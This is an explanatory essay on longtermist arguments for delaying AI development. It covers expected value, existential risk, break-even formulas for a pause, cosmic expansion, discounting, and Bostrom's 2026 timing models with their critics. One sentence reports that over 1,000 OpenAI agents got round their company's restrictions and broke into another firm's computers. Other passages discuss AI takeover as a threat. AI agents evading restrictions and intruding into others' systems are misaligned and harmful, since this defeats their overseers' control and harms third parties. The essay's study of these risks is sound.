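# Longtermist arguments for caution and delay in AI development

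## The argument and the questions that decide it

Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to how their choices affect the far future. Some longtermists use it to argue for slowing the development of artificial intelligence. If advanced AI could end or permanently ruin human civilization, and if extra time for safety work would make that less likely, then what future generations stand to lose may outweigh everything people today would lose from a slowdown. Others who care just as much about the far future think a slowdown would achieve little or make the danger worse.

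Suppose the governments that host the leading AI developers agreed to halt the training of more capable systems for two years. Cures that AI would have helped to find would arrive about two years later, as would a good deal of economic growth, but researchers would have two more years to learn to keep such systems under human control.

The potential gains and losses from delay are both large. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over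 two years. That is an upper limit on the lives a two-year pause could lose, since AI medicine would not have prevented all of these deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pause lowers the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 9%. With roughly eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation. The pause would then do more harm than good if the cures would have worked on everybody and only people now alive count. Counting future people changes the result. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's most conservative estimate is 100 trillion future lives, so the same reduction in risk would save a trillion of them in expectation.

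Delay, in this debate, means any policy that makes a given AI capability arrive later, and a pause is a delay in which frontier development stops for a time. Stopping one activity for a month may delay a capability by less than a month. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week postponement of this kind, assuming other research continued. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

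### Four terms

The trillion lives above are an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, although it will save either 50 or none. An expected value can differ greatly from a best guess when some of the possible outcomes are enormous. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number. But if an estimate assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, allowing a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by a hundred.

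Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives equally. On this view, 20 billion happy lives are twice as good as 10 billion equally happy ones, whether the additional 10 billion people live now or in the year 9000.

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, or a particular threat of one. The definition follows *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why these risks deserve separate treatment. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that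 most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

Extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Nobody goes extinct, but most of what the future could have been is lost. *Homo sapiens* could also evolve into another species that lives at least as well, and on her account the disappearance of the old species would not be a catastrophe. Bostrom's classification also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the most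 advanced technology it could have had, for instance because a stable world regime blocks technical change. A pause that became a permanent ban could therefore be an existential catastrophe. From the size of the potential loss, Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill make this precise with two claims about those decisions. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts about a century from now.

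"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending on malaria bednets with spending on AI safety. Bednets save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill have no hard data for AI safety work, so they use what they regard as cautious guesses. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000. If 100 trillion lives are still to come, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, about 4,000 times as much as bednets do.

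A pause is harder to justify on longtermist grounds than a donation to safety research. Greaves and MacAskill compare the best near-term benefits with far-future benefits available without net near-future harm. Donating to safety research does no net harm in the near term, but going two years without new cures might. Someone can therefore accept strong longtermism as they defend it, fund safety research for that reason, and still need further reasons to support a delay.

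### The argument in eight premises

Spelled out, the longtermist argument for delay runs as follows.

1. The future could contain a vast amount of value, and that value adds up across people and across time.
2. A delay costs only a tiny share of it.
3. An AI catastrophe would forfeit most of it.
4. Delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe.
5. The gain lasts: later disasters do not soon cancel it.
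6. Expected value is the right guide to choice, even when the probabilities are small.
7. Delay does no comparable harm to the long-term future.
8. The means used to bring about the delay are morally permissible.

If all eight premises hold, delay is the better choice even if people now alive lose a great deal by it. A reader can accept or reject each premise separately, and the following sections discuss them in turn. Many people favour caution for reasons that need none of these premises. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for a halt after more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got round the company's restrictions and broke into another firm's computers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and opposes any acceleration, mentions his prospects of reaching 65.

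Premise 1 combines a forecast with a moral view. For the forecast, Greaves and MacAskill use the following rough estimates of the number of future lives. "Digital minds" are conscious beings that run on computers.

| Where civilization lives | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest estimate, the 100 trillion already mentioned, gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, is ten billion times larger. Bostrom gets 10¹⁶ for Earth alone by assuming that a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years. The moral half of the premise is that these lives count in proportion to their number. Totalism implies this, but rival moral views dispute it, and the choice of view matters a good deal. In his 2026 paper, for example,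 Bostrom considers only people who already exist and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for what superintelligence could do for them.

Premise 2 goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The third premise needs its own argument because an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, is not automatically an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that intelligent, sentient successors could replace humanity without disaster from an impartial point of view. Even an AI that felt nothing might create large numbers of beings with good lives.

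People who take the danger seriously disagree about premise 4. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, would help a great deal. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible so that governments can negotiate an international slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a halt would help at all, an objection that would not affect the other seven premises. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that he replied to the senator, "Pause to do what?", and argued that stopping could raise the risk of a takeover.

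The standard view of rational choice supports premise 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, which tells people to choose the act with the highest expected value by their own measure of value, as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality. It also lists four major challenges to the theory, and an argument about AI and the far future has to deal with two of them, unbounded value and imprecise probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but taking it almost certainly means that the 1,000 people die and no one is saved. They regard this as one of the most likely ways for strong longtermism to fail, though they tentatively conclude that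 it survives.

Moderate doubts about premises 3, 4 and 5 barely affect the conclusion, but a drastic one could weaken it considerably. Each premise supplies a factor, and the factors multiply. Suppose the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the catastrophe would forfeit only half of the future's value, and later disasters would destroy half of whatever the pause saves. The gain is then a quarter of one percent of the future. With 100 trillion lives to come, that is 250 billion lives, about 2,000 times the 124 million deaths that set the upper limit on the pause's harm. But if the gain lasted just five centuries, at ten billion lives a century, the vast future beyond them would no longer count. The same one-point cut and half-forfeited future would then yield 250 million lives, only twice the limit.

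If premise 7 fails, the conclusion could be reversed. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Greaves and MacAskill describe how this could lead to a regime that never ends, if a dictator used superintelligent AI to dominate the world and then handed power to a machine successor with the same goals. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point but raises the risk of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by two. The pause would then do net harm in expectation, and the vast size of the future that seemed to justify it would multiply that harm. The high stakes are a reason to choose whichever policy leaves total existential risk lowest. Whether that policy is a delay depends on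 facts about AI and politics, not on how many people might one day live.

Premise 8 concerns what governments and individuals may do to gain time, and a high expected value may not be enough to justify those actions. Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes can override minor moral constraints and personal prerogatives, but they deny that the argument justifies atrocities. They write that even if the French Revolution did bring about a more liberal world, liberal democracy could have come to France without the Reign of Terror.

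## Comparing the cost of delay with a fall in extinction risk

Premise 2, that delay loses only a tiny share of the future, can look false at first. Bostrom begins "Astronomical Waste" by arguing that delay loses an enormous amount of value. Stars throughout the universe give off energy that nobody uses. A civilization that had spread to them could use that energy to support people living good lives, so each year of delay loses a year of such lives.

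To estimate the loss from delay, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore power 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

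Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans only, for readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind. If ten billion people lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives. He regards both estimates as conservative. An earlier estimate of the loss was 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but it assumed that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

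Anyone who wants the greatest total well-being would then seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. If only biological humans are counted, a pause that delayed space settlement by two years would mean 2 × 10²¹ fewer lives. The pause's harm to people alive today would be at most 124 million deaths, which is tiny by comparison.

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong lesson, because none of those lives will exist unless civilization survives long enough to settle other stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so never settling those galaxies would be far worse than settling them late. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it takes only a few lines.

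### The break-even formula

Suppose that an advanced civilization produces value at a steady rate *v* from the day it begins until a fixed end date *T* years from now. Let *p* be the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe if it does not delay. The expected value of going ahead is then *p* × *v* × *T*. A delay of *d* years shortens the productive period to *T* − *d* and raises the probability of survival to *q*. Delay is the better choice when

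*q* × *v* × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *v* × *T*

The rate *v* cancels, and rearranging what remains gives

(*q* − *p*) / *q* > *d* / *T*

The left side is the fall in risk divided by the new probability of survival, and the right side is the share of the future that the delay uses up. The break-even risk reduction is the fall in risk that makes the two sides equal.

If *T* is a billion years, a ten-year delay loses 1 part in 100 million of the future. If survival is close to certain after the delay, the delay is justified once it lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100 million. If survival is only 50% likely after the delay, half that reduction is enough, because in half of all cases there is no future to postpone. Pessimists about AI therefore need a slightly smaller absolute reduction in risk to justify a delay than optimists do.

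The formula also gives the figure in "Astronomical Waste". When risk falls by one percentage point and survival becomes nearly certain, the longest delay worth accepting is 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. If the same reduction brings the probability of survival to only 80%, the longest delay is 12.5 million years. Both limits would be higher for a civilization that would last more than a billion years.

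Because *v* cancels, the number of lives lost each second doesn't affect the comparison. By Bostrom's higher count, a ten-year delay loses 10³⁷ lives. A billion years at that rate contains 10⁴⁵ lives, and one percent of those is 10⁴³, a million times the number lost to the delay. If Bostrom has overestimated the number of stars or the power of future computers, both quantities shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. He slightly overstates the point when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing, since in this example a change of less than 1 in 100 million in that chance would not outweigh the ten-year delay.

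The steady rate is a simplification, since a civilization that starts on one planet would take a very long time to fill a supercluster. If it expands at a constant speed in all directions, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. A delay then removes the last and most populous years before the end date, and the share lost is about 4*d*/*T*, four times the loss at a steady rate. A ten-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk by 1 in 25 million to make up for the loss. Treating the years of delay as empty overstates the loss, because people go on living during a pause and their lives have value too, but this would matter very little next to a population trillions of times larger.

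The choice of *T* can matter far more than either correction. Greaves and MacAskill mention that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, that Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and that stars may go on forming for trillions. A ten-year delay breaks even if it reduces extinction risk by 1 in 20,000 on the shortest of these timescales, and by less than 1 in 100 billion on the longest. These thresholds are all far below the one-percentage-point reduction in the earlier examples.

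### Galaxies lost to cosmic expansion

Even without a fixed end date, a delay can reduce what is achievable in the future, because the accelerating expansion of space carries more and more distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated how fast this happens in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, a sphere that contains about 20 billion galaxies.

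With the expansion of space factored out, the radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion of the volume lost each year is three times the proportion of the radius lost. This is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 1 part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 1 in 5 billion. Three galaxies become unreachable every year, but it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of what is reachable now, and a billion years to lose about 20%. These proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards, although a slower ship starts with a smaller reachable region.

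Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves either humanity's chance of reaching the launch date or what civilization achieves in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion. At that rate, a ten-year delay breaks even with an improvement of 1 part in 500 million, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of about 50 million years. Ord had already used the same yearly figure in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue against a "grand strategy of haste".

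The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bostrom's argument gives a lower figure, 1 part in 10 billion a year, and attributes it to a 2013 blog post by Paul Christiano. The reasoning is that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so nobody should expect its natural processes to destroy much more than a ten-billionth of its potential value in any one year. Ord's figure is the better one to use because he calculated it from measurements of the universe's expansion, whereas the lower figure is a rough guess from the universe's age. The loss from delay is minute on either figure. Ord's does depend on the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" accelerates the expansion. If dark energy behaves very differently, the limits on what humanity can reach would be different too.

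Delay would waste little of the energy in stars, which according to Ord radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilization that arrived late would find nearly all of the original mass still there and might have better ways of getting energy from it. For example, matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilization of digital minds might prefer to wait, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation as today. Ord presents this as an upper limit, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013 and described a delay of several million years as "brief" in this context.

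The table gives the break-even reduction in risk for each measure, on the assumption that survival is nearly certain after the delay.

| What limits the future | Share lost per year | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity lasts 200,000 more years | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Earth stays habitable for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million |
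| Galaxies move out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Stars form for a trillion years | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

### Counting the people alive now

The comparison so far includes only the loss from starting the long-term future later. A delay in AI would also withhold medical and economic progress from people alive today. Including this loss requires an estimate of how many future lives are at stake, because *v* no longer cancels when one side of the comparison is a fixed number of present lives.

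Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Using this estimate, if a delay leads to the deaths of a billion people alive today, it saves as many lives in expectation as it loses when it reduces extinction risk by 1 in 10 million (10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶). A billion deaths is a high estimate for a ten-year delay, because at 170,000 deaths a day, it takes about 16 years for a billion people to die.

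A critic could object that these people would lose much more than an ordinary lifetime. Bostrom calculates that people who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying would live for about 1,400 years on average. If a billion people each lost that many years, the total loss would be 1.4 trillion years of life. The Earth-only future contains 10¹⁸ years of life, so the break-even reduction rises to about 1 in 700,000, which is 14 times the previous figure but still very small.

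The result is different if only people alive today count. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, and he would not accept it for a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. He would accept a one-year delay for a ten-point reduction. Both judgements make sense if the lives at stake are those of the eight billion people alive today. One percent of them is 80 million, far fewer than a billion. Ten percent is 800 million, far more than a year's deaths. On the Earth-only estimate, the one-point reduction he rejects would save 100 trillion lives in expectation. He leaves those lives out because he expects that AI systems that destroyed humanity would build their own civilization, so the long-term future would not be lost.

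The loss to present people and the loss from a later start can be added. If survival is likely, the break-even reduction in extinction risk is roughly *d*/*T* + *L*/*N*, where *L* is the number of present lives lost to the delay and *N* is the number of future lives at stake. For a ten-year delay on the Earth-only estimate, *d*/*T* is 1 in 100 million and *L*/*N* is 1 in 10 million, so most of the loss falls on people alive today. If *N* grows while *T* stays the same, *L*/*N* approaches zero, but the break-even reduction can't fall below *d*/*T*.

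This limit is easy to miss in the larger estimates that Bostrom published in 2013. He estimated that the reachable universe could support 10³⁴ years of biological human life, assuming that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. For minds running on computers, he assumed that stars last five billion years on average and used the computing power figures from his 2003 paper. That gave 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He calls both estimates lower bounds. His assumptions imply about 10¹⁹ stars, while Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ are within reach.

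In one of two worked examples, Bostrom uses the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives. He calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation.

The other example contains an arithmetical error. It gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. It then lowers the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, so the benefit should be 10³⁰ lives. The published paper puts it at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum correctly recalculated the figure in a thread titled *Help me understand this expected value calculation*.

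Correcting it makes the example more dramatic, but the example compares a fall in risk with saving lives today and does not show how long a delay the fall would justify. Over the five billion years that the estimate allows for, the reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would justify a delay of less than two thousandths of a second, even though it is worth 10³⁰ lives. So the vast number of possible future people does not by itself make a long delay worthwhile. The delay must also reduce risk by enough to justify its length. For a pause of a few years, the required reduction is still tiny, about 1 in 70 million for a two-year pause that results in the loss of 124 million present lives, on the Earth-only estimate.

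### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula gives the reduction in risk that a delay would need to achieve, but it provides no evidence that any real delay would achieve it. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom states his old result conditionally, writing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view "if they lower existential risk". The condition matters because the break-even point is so close to zero. If a ten-year delay raised the risk by one percentage point, the added danger would do about a million times as much harm as the lost decade, and the same arithmetic would favour speeding AI up.

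The formula also applies only if development resumes after a known number of years, *d*, and civilization then achieves everything it otherwise would have. If a ten-year pause had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance could be 100,000 times the loss from the ten years themselves.

The comparison also requires the catastrophe to be total and irreversible. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, also by Ord, explains that the value of preventing an existential catastrophe grows with the size of the whole future because the catastrophe could happen in our own time and would rule out any later recovery. If half the future's value survived an AI takeover, the reduction in takeover risk needed to justify delay would at most double, which hardly matters when the threshold is 1 in 100 million.

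The argument also assumes that a civilization that survives AI has a good chance of lasting for something like *T* years. If other disasters were bound to end it within 500 years, a two-year pause would have to lower extinction risk from AI by 0.4 percentage points to break even, which is more than some estimates suggest a pause could achieve.

Most of these calculations leave out other civilizations. Bostrom acknowledges that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled it by the time humans could get there. Human extinction would be a smaller loss to the universe if others filled the same galaxies with good lives. But delay could cause humanity a greater loss, because a rival might claim galaxies that cosmic expansion would have left within reach for billions of years.

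Bostrom also makes the moral assumption that future lives would be worth living, which he considers weak because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. His main argument presupposes totalism as well. He concludes that someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway has to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

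## Which moral premises the conclusion needs

Totalism is enough to justify a long delay, but so is a weaker view. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom requires only that one person's welfare not count for less because many other happy people exist, and that a benefit not count for less because it comes later. He leaves open what makes a life go well. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure reaches the same conclusion, because a catastrophe would prevent vast amounts of those too.

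Bostrom then relaxes both conditions. For example, diversity might be part of what makes the world good, and each increase in population might add less of it. The conclusion still holds if some other significant part of the good keeps adding up as the population grows. He also thinks the conclusion still holds with "some degree of time-discounting", though for delays of millions of years, this is true only if the discount rate is extremely low.

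### Discounting future well-being

The relevant discounting here is pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight merely because it comes later. The chance that the future never arrives is a separate reason to discount, and the break-even formula already accounts for it through the probability of survival.

At a rate of 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now has about 1/20,000 of the weight of a life today. Postponing the whole future by one year makes all of it worth 1% less. If *r* is the discount rate and the future has no fixed end, a delay of *d* years multiplies its value by e^(−*rd*). Delay is then the better choice when

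*q* × e^(−*rd*) > *p*, or *d* < ln(*q*/*p*) / *r*

where *p* and *q* are again the chances of survival without and with the delay. If the delay raises survival from 99% to nearly 100%, the longest delay worth accepting at 1% a year is almost exactly one year. Without discounting it was ten million years. A two-year pause would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points, and a ten-year pause by about 9.5. As in the undiscounted formula, the number of people in the future makes no difference to these figures.

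The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies ten years of delay. To get back to ten million years, the rate has to fall to about one part in a billion a year. The same reduction justifies a two-year pause at any rate up to 0.5% a year.

These figures assume that the years of delay have no value, which matters more when the near future accounts for so much of the total value. If a year during the pause is half as good as a year after it, one percentage point justifies a delay of about two years at a 1% rate, instead of one.

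Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument, and they concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. They report that moral philosophers almost universally accept a zero rate. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic experts on discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate. One argument against a positive rate is that, at 1% a year, one death in 1026 would count as worse than 20,000 deaths in 2026 simply because it happened earlier.

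Favouring one's own contemporaries, unlike applying a discount rate, need not compound over time. Suppose each future person, however distant, counts for a thousandth as much as a person alive today. On the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a two-year pause that results in the deaths of 124 million people alive today would have to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 80,000, compared with about 1 in 70 million if everyone counted equally. Both reductions are much smaller than those that advocates of a pause hope for.

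### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, the effects that matter are those on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. Extinction is bad on this view because it cuts lives short, but the absence of later generations is no further loss, since nobody exists to suffer it.

If a policy matters only for how it affects people who would exist with or without it, then in practice almost the only people who count are those alive now. Any policy large enough to change the long-term future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so different people are born. Hardly anyone in the far future would exist both with the policy and without it, so the policy could make hardly any of them better or worse off. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty for ethics the non-identity problem.

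Bostrom considered the person-affecting case in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody alive would live to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He thought this was comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, and therefore very important but not overriding. But if some people alive today might survive for an extremely long time, they would have an enormous personal stake in both safety and speed.

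Bostrom develops that second possibility in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

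The simplest version of his model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they can expect 1,400, unless the launch kills everyone. If *x* is the probability that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on what medicine can achieve. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, it would drop to 33%.

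The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it does not show that launching now is better than launching in five years. It also depends on accepting a near-certainty of early death for a small chance of a very long life, which many people would refuse. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that calling such a risk "acceptable" based on this model would be highly misleading.

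His next model allows waiting. In each year of delay, about one person in 40 dies and safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. The table gives the delay that maximizes life expectancy for people alive today.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
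| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are both about 2%, so the best delay is short.

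Discounting affects this argument differently from the longtermist one. With a 50% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, launching at once is optimal in the model if all years of life count equally. At a 3% discount rate, the optimal wait is 29 years, because discounting shrinks the value of the centuries of extra life people could gain but not the danger of dying soon. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is optimal again.

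In Bostrom's analysis, giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the best delay, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait. Greaves and MacAskill think the same priority strengthens the case for reducing catastrophic risk when future generations count.

Bostrom's most detailed models separate the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time between its completion and its full deployment. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can test the real system and use it to help them, so the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He therefore finds a case for a short, late pause even when he leaves out all future generations, although he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular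 policy.

The paper leaves out the longtermist side of the question. In a note to the online version, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective that aims to minimize existential risk, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". The paper therefore does not retract "Astronomical Waste".

#### Objections to the 2026 paper

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when challenged. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to study this question and postponing the one that includes future people. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but largely leaves out what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of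 an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall view. He sees it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and thinks the parts are worth studying one at a time. He accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly to support acceleration.

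The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's point about consent, because a heart patient agrees to a risk to their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence would be putting everyone at risk.

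The model's recommendations also change a lot if people care even moderately about those who come after them. One reader reran the model with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress in reducing it, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The recommended launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

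A totalist would wait much longer, even with the same starting risk and rate of progress in AI safety. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, each further year of delay is worthwhile for about 140 years, assuming safety keeps improving at 10% a year and nothing else threatens civilization in the meantime. If other dangers carried an existential risk of 0.1% a year, the figure would fall to about 29 years.

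#### When the population survives

Person-affecting views offer more support for caution if an AI catastrophe would leave a large population living badly. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a lock-in, in which civilization enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Many people would live in the future either way, but the lock-in would affect how well they live.

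"Wide" person-affecting views can count a bad lock-in as a loss even though different people would exist with and without it. These views pair people in one outcome with people in the other and compare how well off the two members of each pair are. "Narrow" views treat the two populations as incomparable, which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible. They add that preventing a bad lock-in would be worthwhile even if the future were likely to contain more misery than happiness, because a long-lasting civilization would exist either way. These arguments do not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

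### Average and bounded value

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. Adding people does not in itself improve the world, but the argument for delay can still hold. Future people would so outnumber everyone born so far that the quality of their lives would practically determine the average. If they lived better than people have up to now, an early extinction would leave the average much lower than it could have been. The losses from a two-year pause, spread over 10¹⁶ lives, would hardly affect it, so a tiny fall in extinction risk would still justify the pause. If future lives were going to be worse than past ones, however, extinction would keep the average up, and the same reasoning would count against preventing it. The conclusion therefore depends on a forecast that future lives will be better than past ones,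 whereas under totalism they need only be worth living.

On a bounded view, each additional good life improves the future by less than the one before, and the total value never rises above a ceiling. The case for a pause then depends on how high that ceiling is. If the future is worth as much as saving a trillion lives today, a two-year pause that results in 124 million deaths has to lower the risk of losing that future by about 0.012 percentage points to be justified. If the future is worth only ten billion lives, the pause has to lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. Starting late loses almost no value if civilization lasts long enough to get close to the ceiling anyway, and some longtermists use this point to defend maxipok. A bounded view therefore defeats the case for a short pause only if the ceiling is low enough to make the future worth little more than the people alive today.

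### From what is best to what one ought to do

A person can agree that giving away most of her income would have the best results and still deny that she has a duty to do it. Similarly, she can think that a delay in AI development would be best without thinking that anyone ought to impose one. Philosophers distinguish axiological claims, which are about which outcomes or options are better, from deontic claims, which are about what people ought to do.

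Greaves and MacAskill defend two forms of strong longtermism, both about today's most important decisions. The axiological form is a claim about how good the options are. The deontic form holds that people ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

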